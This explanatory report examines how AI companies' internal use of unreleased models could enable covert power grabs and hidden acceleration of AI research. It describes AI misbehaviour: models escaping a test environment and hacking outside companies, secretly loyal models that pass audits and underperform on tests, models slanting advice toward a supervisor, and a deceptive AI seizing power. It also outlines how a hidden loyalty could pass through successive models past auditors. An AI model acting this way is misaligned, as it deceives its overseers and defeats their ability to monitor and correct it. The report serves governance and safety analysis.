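# Restricting AI Companies' Use of Their Own Unreleased Models to Prevent Covert Power Grabs and Hidden Acceleration

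## What internal deployment is and why it escapes limits on public release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for real work and not only for testing. The term usually refers to the use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop these models. Their employees tend to get a new model weeks or months before customers do, and the model is called unreleased until the public can use it.

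Many of these companies' safety policies centre on the moment of release. Since 2025, a number of researchers have argued that this leaves two dangers uncovered. The first is a covert power grab, in which insiders (engineers, executives and any government officials working inside a project) use a model nobody outside has seen to prepare an illegitimate seizure of a state or an institution. The second is hidden acceleration, in which a company uses its models to design and train their successors, and its progress speeds up so much that outsiders cannot see or measure the change in time to respond.

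### From training to release

A company first trains a model to predict a large body of text, then trains it further on tasks, rewarding successful attempts. This further training produces usable snapshots of the model long before it ends. Engineers test the snapshots, some teams start working with them, and eventually the company opens one to most of its staff. Outsiders get access later. The company may start with selected partners, such as private customers or government testers, before selling the model to the public, usually with filters and refusal training that early internal versions may lack.

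Development and internal deployment can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used widely while Anthropic was still developing it. Anthropic set aside 24 hours before opening the model to wide internal use to stress-test its alignment, roughly its tendency to act as its developers intend.

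*Beware delaying public deployment*, an informal policy note, reports that Anthropic voluntarily kept Claude Mythos from general release for more than four months. It also reports that the US government held back two other models, through export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and a restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The note warns that such delays, even if well meant, widen the capability gap, the difference in ability between a company's best internal model and the best model available outside. Staff can keep using a model while its release is delayed. The note therefore tentatively advises against delaying release unless AI development slows down too. Whether companies should release some models at all is a separate dispute.

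### Why companies use their best models at home first

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to keep models internal. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour is the work of its own researchers. A model that can do part of that work helps the company build the next model sooner, and the next model can do a larger part. The leading company is then best placed to extend its lead, a dynamic the report describes as "winner takes all". Past some point, a company may gain more by keeping a model to itself than by selling it. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of advanced systems to be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for their whole service life.

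The first part of this argument has decent evidence behind it. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Research may not speed up as much as individual productivity, because a researcher who writes code four times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

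There is less evidence for the last part of the argument. The 2026 delays came from safety concerns and government action, and no one has said that a company delayed a release to disadvantage competitors. The result is much the same for people outside the company, because it is using its strongest model where they can't see it.

### Why a rule about release does not reach it

Three months before the Apollo report, the AI evaluation group METR had already set out the basic problem. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) starts from an analogy with ordinary products. A car maker runs crash tests before it sells a car, and that is early enough, because an unsold car endangers hardly anyone. Testing before release makes sense for AI if the danger likewise comes from customers. METR's claim is that a good part of it does not:

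- A thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as they exist.
- An employee can misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers.

A test that comes after months of staff use cannot prevent anything staff did in those months. Theft is a harder problem, because a company can end the risk of misuse by switching off access, but a trained model remains worth stealing even if nobody is using it. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments demand strict security long before anyone uses the product.

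METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to keep testing before release, which it thinks can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or learning from it how to build weapons of mass destruction. To show why public knowledge of capabilities matters, METR gives the example of a "helpful-only" image generator, a version without the training or filters that would make it refuse harmful requests. People who know that such a system can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene will distrust pictures accordingly, but whoever has the system can fool people who don't know.

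In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI described its safeguards as "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and that Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing.

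These incidents happened in evaluation runs, where testers have a reason to switch safeguards off, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the protections on everyday staff use, but good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Rules that apply only at release are based on the assumption that it can't.

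### Two definitions and four test cases

Regulating internal deployment requires defining it, and the two most developed definitions differ. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Their report covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, but among those systems, exclusivity determines whether a deployment is internal.

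Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by what it does, not by whether the developer alone can use it. Such a model carries out "privileged tasks", meaning those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the company's core systems. They define it this way because most of the questions an outsider would ask (how much autonomy the model has, who checks its work, how far it has automated research) matter just as much when the model is also on sale. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use.

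Neither paper works through the four cases below. The verdicts follow from the wording of each definition.

| Case | Stix and colleagues: exclusive to the developer | Charnock and colleagues: does privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluation run on a new model | Counts, since only the developer has access | The model under test does not count; a model that writes or grades the test does |
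| An unreleased model that a few partners can also use | Does not count, on a strict reading | Counts if staff use it for privileged tasks |
| A released model that prepares training data for its successor | Does not count | Counts |
| An in-house research model that only proves theorems | Counts | Does not count, unless the theorems feed into the company's AI work |

Under a strict reading of the exclusivity test, a company could take a model out of the definition by giving one friendly customer an account. The test also doesn't cover a released model used to develop its successor, so a company could automate much of its research without ever holding back a model.

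The task test has a less obvious gap. The list of privileged tasks leaves out planning a political campaign, breaking into a ministry's network and writing propaganda, and a few insiders could keep a model for those purposes. Charnock and colleagues partly address this. They expect that any model available only to its developer will very likely do some privileged work, and because their definition covers whole models rather than single uses, one privileged task would make the model subject to the reporting they propose. Their expectation is probably right for a company's main internal model, but it is less likely to hold for a copy that a small group has set aside, which might never do a privileged task.

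The broad sense of internal deployment, real work by staff whether or not the public has the model, covers every case here except the evaluation run. Yet the break-ins of July 2026 came from evaluation runs. A rule that exempts testing would need a separate provision for containment, or it would not cover the best-documented harm so far.

It seems to me a mistake to look for one definition to serve both worries.

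A rule against covert power grabs has to cover all uses of models that few people can access, while one against hidden acceleration has to cover AI research done with any model, regardless of who else has access to it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Public figures on the capability gap are scarce, and the best of them concern Anthropic. They use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number so that models of very different strength can be compared. Equal steps on the index are closer to equal ratios of ability than to equal amounts. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

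The data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which plots Anthropic's public models and several internal snapshots on this scale. METR wanted to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and concluded that the pace had about doubled. Brinton's November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*, uses the same chart to measure the gap between internal and public capability. Brinton subtracted the public level from the internal one for each day from late February, when an early Mythos Preview appears on the chart, to late September, when an unnamed "Model 4" appears. The average difference is about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 with an allowance for the period of Claude Fable's rollback, and falls to 4.5 under another assumption.

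Points are easier to interpret when converted into time. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, which dprkay reads off METR's chart, 5 points equal about nine weeks of progress, and Brinton's range of 4.5 to 5.4 points equals eight to ten weeks. The conversion depends heavily on the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would put that earlier rate near 15 points a year. At that pace, the same 5 points would have taken almost four months. So if progress keeps accelerating, a lead can shrink in calendar time while staying just as large in ability.

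The average also hides a lot of variation. Two of the internal snapshots, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two snapshots of the same underlying model. All these scores have large error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that some of the pattern may be noise.

The 5-point gap may understate what insiders have. METR dates an internal snapshot from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had access. Sole access by a small team is the central worry about power grabs. The gap also leaves out computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000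 times more computing power than ordinary users do. Even if the true multiple is far smaller, a company could do much more than its customers with the identical model, and the gap would be zero points. An ability score also doesn't show whether the internal version has its safeguards on.

Brinton's figure could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. A single index can hide a jump in one field, such as hacking, when gains elsewhere are modest. METR's estimate of the acceleration also drops from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Anthropic also redacted a majority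 of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinton's figure is best taken as a rough measure of one company's lead over seven months, and most companies have published nothing comparable.

### Where the proposals came from

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their research. This is one of the stricter proposals for governing internal use, all of which are less than two years old. The proposals take three forms. With logging, the company records who used a model, when, for what task and with how much computing power. With disclosure, it tells regulators, outside evaluators or the public something about that use. A cap is a binding limit on who may use an unreleased model, for which tasks, how much or for how long.

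In a January 2025 essay, METR called for closer monitoring of internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The two founding reports followed in April 2025. One of them, *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Stix and colleagues, focused on controls within the company and examined how other industries handle hazardous materials, such as biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, before they reach the market. Rules in those industries often limit who may handle the material even within the organisation that makes it. The report therefore recommended tiered access to internal models, a board and a technical team to oversee their use, and sharing safety information with cleared staff and government agencies.

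Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the other report, on AI-enabled coups, which started instead from the question of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Charnock and colleagues later included in their list of what companies should disclose roughly how many employees can use the internal models and how senior those employees are. They cited both reports to argue that outsiders need to know how few people control the most powerful systems.

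## How insiders could use unreleased models to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the AI strategy institute Forethought, is the fullest account of how insiders might prepare a covert power grab. Davidson answered questions and objections about it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

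### Drawing the boundaries

A covert power grab differs from four related cases. A company that wins most of the AI market by selling better models becomes very powerful, but lawfully, and a government can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. A company that conceals a safety incident or misleads its investors may break the law, but courts can still punish it. The leader of an open coup acts in public and claims a right to do so. In an AI takeover, the system pursues its own goals rather than those of a person.

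These boundaries can blur over time. In one scenario from Forethought, a company replaces all its employees with AI, grows enormously rich and acquires factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government, worried about a monopoly, moves to split it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build swarms of small drones for use against military and political leaders. Everything before that order could be ordinary market dominance, so a government that waited for a clearly illegal act would act too late.

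Davidson told AXRP that scholars commonly separate two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize important buildings and declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened over many years in Venezuela. Davidson adds the corporate coup, in which the leaders of an AI company take over a state. It has little precedent beyond the "banana republics", where a rich American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country. Davidson knew of no arms maker that had tried to overthrow its own government. An arms maker would need soldiers to use its weapons, and soldiers are loyal to the law. Several suppliers would also have to conspire. Davidson worries that AI could remove both obstacles.

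### The argument in five premises

The argument applies to AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning.

1. Seizing and holding a state has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people, and its makers could train it to obey one person or a small group.
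3. The best AI may be open to only a few people, because few organisations can build it and because those organisations may restrict it internally.
4. Those few people can hide how capable their AI is and what they use it for.
5. Some of them will want more power and will act if they see a good chance.

If all five premises hold, a small group could take over a state, even an established democracy, before anyone who could stop it noticed. Forethought's report discusses the fifth premise least and mostly assumes motive, but the argument fails without that premise.

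History supports the first premise. Davidson described to AXRP a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. But plotters need active help from fewer people than one might expect. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as a contest over expectations. Everyone in the army wants to avoid a bloodbath and be on the winning side, so the plotters capture radio stations to convince each soldier that the others have already accepted the new regime. A tenth of an army can win if the rest don't know that most of their comrades object.

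AI would therefore not have to replace a whole army. Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. One scenario in Forethought's report involves no robots. Most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. The adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station, except that each officer hears the message privately from a source they trust.

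### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, each of which gives a small group something it would otherwise need many willing people to provide.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, or a company could train the AI systems that do its engineering to carry out any legal instruction because stricter ethical rules would slow them down. Neither requires hidden code, and either might look reasonable at the time. These systems would be dangerous because they would replace people who sometimes refuse unlawful or unethical orders.

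*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories, each reporting to a human supervisor. The models tilted their recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests without being told to, and often presented the result as objective business advice. The experiment compared changes across conditions and included placebo tests, and the results pointed to the chief executive's own incentives as the cause, not the circumstances of the company or project. Slanting business advice is far from helping with a coup, but the finding suggests that models can develop some loyalty to whoever is in charge without anyone training them to.

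A secret loyalty is an AI model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the beneficiary the "principal", who could be a company executive, a foreign state or another powerful actor. Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. These loyalties can escape black-box auditing, which examines only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders found this narrow behaviour, but a loyalty designed to escape notice would be harder to find.

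Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable models. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reasons to restrict them, even among their own staff. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal risk, and a head of state could demand it, citing national security. Forethought notes that senior figures can also direct more computing power to their own projects, which gives them an advantage even over colleagues who use the same model.

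The three factors reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access can get expert help in planting a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model can in turn create exclusive access by performing at full strength only for its principal, which a list of account holders wouldn't reveal.

### How a loyalty could spread from one model to an army

The route from a company's internal model to a military system has several stages. Forethought's account can be put together like this:

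1. The company hands more of its research to AI agents that follow any legal instruction from management. Planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so the agents have no rule against it.
2. An executive tells the agents to make the next model secretly loyal. The agents create the training data, run the training and teach the model to behave normally under testing.
3. The company puts the new model to work on its own research. That model helps to build its successor and gives it the same loyalty, and the successor does the same for the model after that.
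4. Auditors examine a later model and find nothing. Their own AI tools are weaker than the company's, or the company doesn't let them see the training data and the model's internals.
5. The government buys the model. Defence contractors use it to design the software for drones, vehicles and communication networks, and it builds the loyalty into those too.
6. In a crisis, the executive gives the order and the systems obey.

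An audit at purchase may come too late, because several generations of compromised models could already have worked on passing it. The best place to stop compromised models from producing more of them is therefore inside the company, in the early stages.

Davidson himself told AXRP about several serious obstacles. If a company has kept a copy of the model's weights, someone might invent a better test, run it five years later and expose the scheme. Records of the training data may survive, and some employees have tools for deeper analysis. A would-be plotter might conclude that the risk of getting caught is too high for much of the period in which AI is rapidly improving.

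Extending the plot to military systems looks even harder. Davidson thinks a modern military would more likely use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment than have a general-purpose model fly its drones. The plotters would need to control enough of these systems without contractors noticing a flaw in the designs. Armed forces already check for foreign sabotage, and the same checks might catch a domestic plot. The demonstrations in open-weight models are evidence for only the second stage of the chain, and those models get far less scrutiny than a major commercial release.

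### Whether the capabilities exist yet

Davidson and colleagues wrote in their April 2025 report that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. Part of that gap has since closed, most visibly in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself.

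Mythos matters for coups mainly because it reduces the number of people needed to carry one out. Disrupting a bank network or a ministry used to take a team of skilled hackers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. With a model like Mythos, a much smaller group could attempt it, and a well-timed disruption during a disputed election might help them more than a large force would at another time. On this view, the near-term danger comes more from the few people who control access to such models than from a model that could carry out a coup by itself.

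The hacking route in Forethought's report ends with the attacker commandeering autonomous weapons. This requires a military that has already deployed them widely, and Mythos couldn't be used this way without one. Blacking out a city also wouldn't by itself give the attacker control of the government. The advantage of exclusive access should fade as rival companies and eventually open models catch up, although by then more outsiders could carry out the same attacks.

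Anthropic responded to this danger with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access to Mythos so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This makes a successful attack less likely, whether by a foreign state or by someone inside an AI company. But it also leaves one private company to decide which infrastructure deserves protection and whom to trust with a dangerous tool. A faction planning to take power would therefore have a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

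The evidence on persuasion and strategic planning is patchier. In an AXRP interview, Davidson recalled an experiment in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum ranked at or near the top percentile for persuasiveness. This surprised him because he hadn't thought companies were training for persuasion. He expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding or mathematics because political plans are hard to score automatically. AI has improved a great deal since that interview, but METR's recent measurements rely heavily on tasks with clear answers, so they don't show how good a model would be at plotting a power grab.

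Routes to power that rely on hacking, propaganda and planning are therefore much closer to being feasible than those that rely on robot armies. They also require the most human cooperation in the final stage, because people still have to staff the ministries and command the troops.

### Whether access will narrow and whether anyone can hide it

In a report for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to fall because training costs keep rising, a government might merge projects for security reasons, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest. They noted that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark.

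Publicly available figures do not yet show a company with an overwhelming lead. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models have a lead of about two months, and most of the company's employees could already use those models. A two-month lead might be enough to find and exploit a set of software flaws before anyone else. It would help much less with a plot that takes years, unless progress accelerates so much that two months makes a far larger difference in ability.

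Hiding a model's capabilities is difficult while thousands of employees use it, but much easier once AI does most of the development work. Forethought points out that a small group could then build stronger models without involving anyone else. The group could also instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. The fourth premise therefore depends on the second, because insiders can keep the largest secrets only after AI has replaced the people who would have known about them.

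Davidson told AXRP that he thinks it quite likely that company leaders will use their influence over AI to gain a little more power, citing Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok's prompts to make it promote political views Musk likes. Whether leaders would take an outrageous step, such as ordering a secret loyalty, is a separate question. When pressed for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". He sketched two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether the number should be higher because there are at least two routes, one through a company and one through the government. The calculation shows where he sees uncertainty, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

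### Rivals, employees and refusals as checks

A rival company with models of similar strength could be a powerful check. Davidson thinks that even two independent developers would bring much of the benefit, because each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. Rivals can check each other only if they stay close in ability and somebody gives them access to each other's models. A competitor that sees only the public version can't audit what a few executives use internally. Competition also might not stop a president, because a handful of companies may find it hard to refuse a government's demands.

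Employees are probably the best check at present. If a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, someone would soon tell the press. People also move between AI companies and take general knowledge with them, as Filan pointed out, which makes it harder for one company to get far ahead in secret.

But a plot might need only a few employees. Davidson says the ideal conspiracy would include both the people who shape a model's values in the last stage of training and the people who test for hidden goals. The first group would not need the testers if it could read their code and train the model to pass their tests, so he favours keeping the teams separate. The deeper problem is that AI may replace the employees altogether, including any who might have refused to help or reported the plot.

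Could the model itself refuse? Forethought wants companies to train models to reject requests for help with a coup, with breaking the company's security or with planting a secret loyalty. It also lists reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- The written rules may fail to cover some situation, and clever prompting may get around them.
- Much of a plot looks like legitimate work. Lobbying is legal, and a defender has to find a software flaw before fixing it.
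- A plotter can spread a plan across many sessions, each of them harmless by itself.

Insiders, unlike customers, may also be able to use a helpful-only model or make one, since almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals. Research staff routinely retrain models for legitimate reasons. A company could reduce this risk by making a helpful-only model only for a particular safety test and deleting it afterwards, instead of keeping a general one, but whoever controls the training process could still recreate it. Refusals therefore do more to stop an ordinary employee, who has to use the model as it is, than to stop the people who decide how the company trains it.

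### What a board can do: the case of Anthropic

A company's board can ordinarily dismiss its chief executive, so it is the natural place to look for a check on someone at the top. Anthropic's plans are unusually well documented because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which three groups hold different powers:

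| Who holds the shares | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| Employees other than the founders, through Class E | Votes on certain limited matters only |

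Public investors will buy Class A shares and divide the other 49.9% of the general vote with other Class A holders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public investors generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among the Class A votes. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint holding company for 90 days.

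Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. As Lichtenberg reports, the four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. On paper, this arrangement is a check on a chief executive because the founders, unlike the controlling shareholders of many technology companies, cannot vote out a majority of the board.

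It is less clear how much the trust could do in a conflict. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), just before the filing the trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than one focused on AI safety.

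If that reading is right, the founders would need their employees' support to get around the trust, which is a check on the founders' power. That check depends on having enough employees who are independent enough to refuse. A company that had automated most of its research might have far fewer such employees.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic is using an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and corporate governance committee, according to the same report. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have long used to defend against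 hostile takeovers.

Much of this protects the company against outside pressure, especially from investors who want more profit and less caution. That could matter if a power grab starts with somebody buying control. It does less to stop an executive from misusing a model in private, because directors can't object to what they don't know about. The right to dismiss the chief executive is useful only if the board has reliable information about who is using the strongest models and for what.

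### Could the attempt hand power to the AI instead?

On AXRP, Filan gave Davidson a reason why corporate coups would be less likely. A company that trains an AI to hide its loyalties has shown that this is possible, so its leaders ought to worry that the model is deceiving them too and will keep whatever power they help it seize. Filan argued that even an executive who is 95% confident in the model would be taking a 5% chance of an AI takeover, which is a poor bet for someone who already has wealth and a pleasant life.

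Davidson was not convinced. A company could know that a model can deceive without having much reason to think it would deceive the company. It could also keep its best tests out of the model's training, so that the model could fool outside auditors but not its makers. And if the company had already decided the model was safe enough to sell, it is unclear why adding a loyalty would make it much more likely to rebel. Davidson did concede that plotters would probably have to push their AI into the military faster than they otherwise would, and that leaders who took misalignment seriously might hesitate to do that.

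The hesitation helps only if the leaders are well informed and cautious, and overconfident people are more likely to attempt a coup. Forethought considers the case where they are wrong about their model, and the coup might succeed only until the AI takes power for itself. The plotters would also have weakened their own defences. Most people would oppose them, so they couldn't ask many humans to supervise the AI, and they would have to trust it when it had the most to gain from betraying them.

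This comparison gives little reason to tolerate a human takeover. Preventing one might do more harm than good if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and also ended the reckless race between companies. But a coup in one country would not end competition with other countries, and a coup leader who depended on a deceptive AI would at most have delayed an AI takeover. The argument is a good reason to avoid measures that reduce one danger by increasing the other. It is a weak objection to recording what a company's models do or auditing them for hidden goals, since both can expose a disloyal person as well as a disloyal model.

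Monitoring for a rogue AI means looking for activity that nobody authorised. This could miss a chief executive's project to take power, which would be fully authorised, with a budget and a plausible description. Davidson therefore suggests monitoring all large uses of computing power, whoever approved them.

### Which steps depend on secrecy

Limits on a developer's internal use of its models can help only against plots that have to involve the developer, and they help most when those plots also have to stay secret within the company.

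| Step | Does it need secrecy inside the developer? |
|---|---|
| Replacing researchers with AI that obeys management | No. A company can do it openly to save time and money |
| Training a secret loyalty into an internal model | Yes. Training data, code or usage records could expose it |
| Passing the loyalty on to later models | Yes, at every generation |
| Concealing how capable a model is | Yes |
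| Using a model privately to plan a takeover or prepare a cyberattack | Yes, until the plotters act |
| Selling a compromised model to the government | Partly. The sale is open, but the flaw has to stay hidden |
| Building weapons with AI | Partly. The designs are easy to hide, the factories less so |
| Making official AI systems obey a head of state | No |

The last row matters because Davidson regards the open executive coup as technically easier than a corporate one. A president who claims a legal right to the army's obedience doesn't need to fool any auditors, and records of internal use at an AI company would reveal nothing the president hadn't already announced. Replacing the staff, in the first row, also requires no secrecy, so a limit that covers only concealed activity would miss it. But it makes concealment possible by removing the people who would have noticed everything in the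 next four rows.

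## How unreleased models could speed up AI research unseen

A company that replaces its researchers with AI may also improve its models much faster than before. Hidden acceleration occurs when the company conceals this speed-up from outsiders.

Faster research and secrecy can occur separately. If a company published its research metrics every week and sold each model as soon as it finished training, outsiders could see its research accelerate. Another company might keep a model to itself for a year while its research continued at its usual pace, hiding only a year of ordinary progress.

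Fast progress and delayed disclosure do more damage together, because the amount of progress outsiders miss is roughly its pace multiplied by the delay before they hear of it. Brinton's estimate of Anthropic's internal lead converts to about nine weeks at the present pace. If progress ran ten times faster and the company became no more secretive, outsiders would still be about nine weeks behind, but those weeks would contain as much progress as 21 months do today.

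Companies can also conceal this acceleration unintentionally. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. Better software also leaves few physical traces. A better training method runs on chips the company already has, whereas a new data centre needs a site, a grid connection and thousands of chips, all of which outsiders can observe.

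### The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the company's total research effort, and that effort produces a still more capable model. Davidson's key question is whether this loop speeds up over time even if the company's computing power stays fixed. If it does, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

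A loop like this doesn't necessarily accelerate. The AI workforce grows, but each further gain takes more work than the last because researchers find the easy improvements first. The parameter r, the returns to research effort, measures the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort spent on it doubles.

Take a company in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra labour gives the time it takes:

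| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 0.72 times |

At 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. Each doubling takes longer than the last if the value is below 1 and less time if it is above 1, so above 1 progress accelerates even without new chips.

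The calculation works only if AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, that part does not get faster when the software improves. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous, the last tenth would take as long as before, so the whole job could go at most ten times faster. Partial automation can still speed up a company's research a lot, but the speedup keeps compounding only if AI takes over the remaining human work too.

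The most prominent recent estimates come from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to a Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026), the paper's central estimates of r are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three fields of AI research. If such returns held up after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

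A lot depends on where in that range r lies. In the simple model above, if r is 1.9, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 7 doublings, when software is 128 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, that takes about 20 doublings, which would make software about a million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

The estimates of r also rely on past data. Roughly speaking, economists divide the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. But AI laboratories also gained compute for experiments over those years, so crediting researchers with all the gains overstates what extra labour could do with a fixed supply of chips. For a company that can add AI workers but not chips, r may be lower, and a small drop from 1.2 would put it below 1. Dong, Chan and colleagues themselves accept that AI's productivity gains have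 not clearly passed the threshold for runaway acceleration.

### How much of the research AI already does

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

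*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) also cites Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But the share of code AI writes reveals little about its autonomy, because in the spring AI was already writing a great deal of the company's code while it could do almost none of the research without close supervision. A better sign is whether a system can work for hours or days without losing track of its task as it forms a hypothesis, sets up the experiment, works out why it failed and tries again.

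Suppose the 26% is the share of staff time once spent on work that AI now does instantly, and that people do the rest as before. The company would then get through its old workload only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

The rise from 1% to 26% is more striking than the 26% itself. That pace can't last long, because the share can't exceed 100% and the remaining tasks are probably harder. But two more doublings from 26% would cover all the tasks. Stan reports that some tentative extrapolations in the paper put the automation of months-long AI research projects at around mid-2028.

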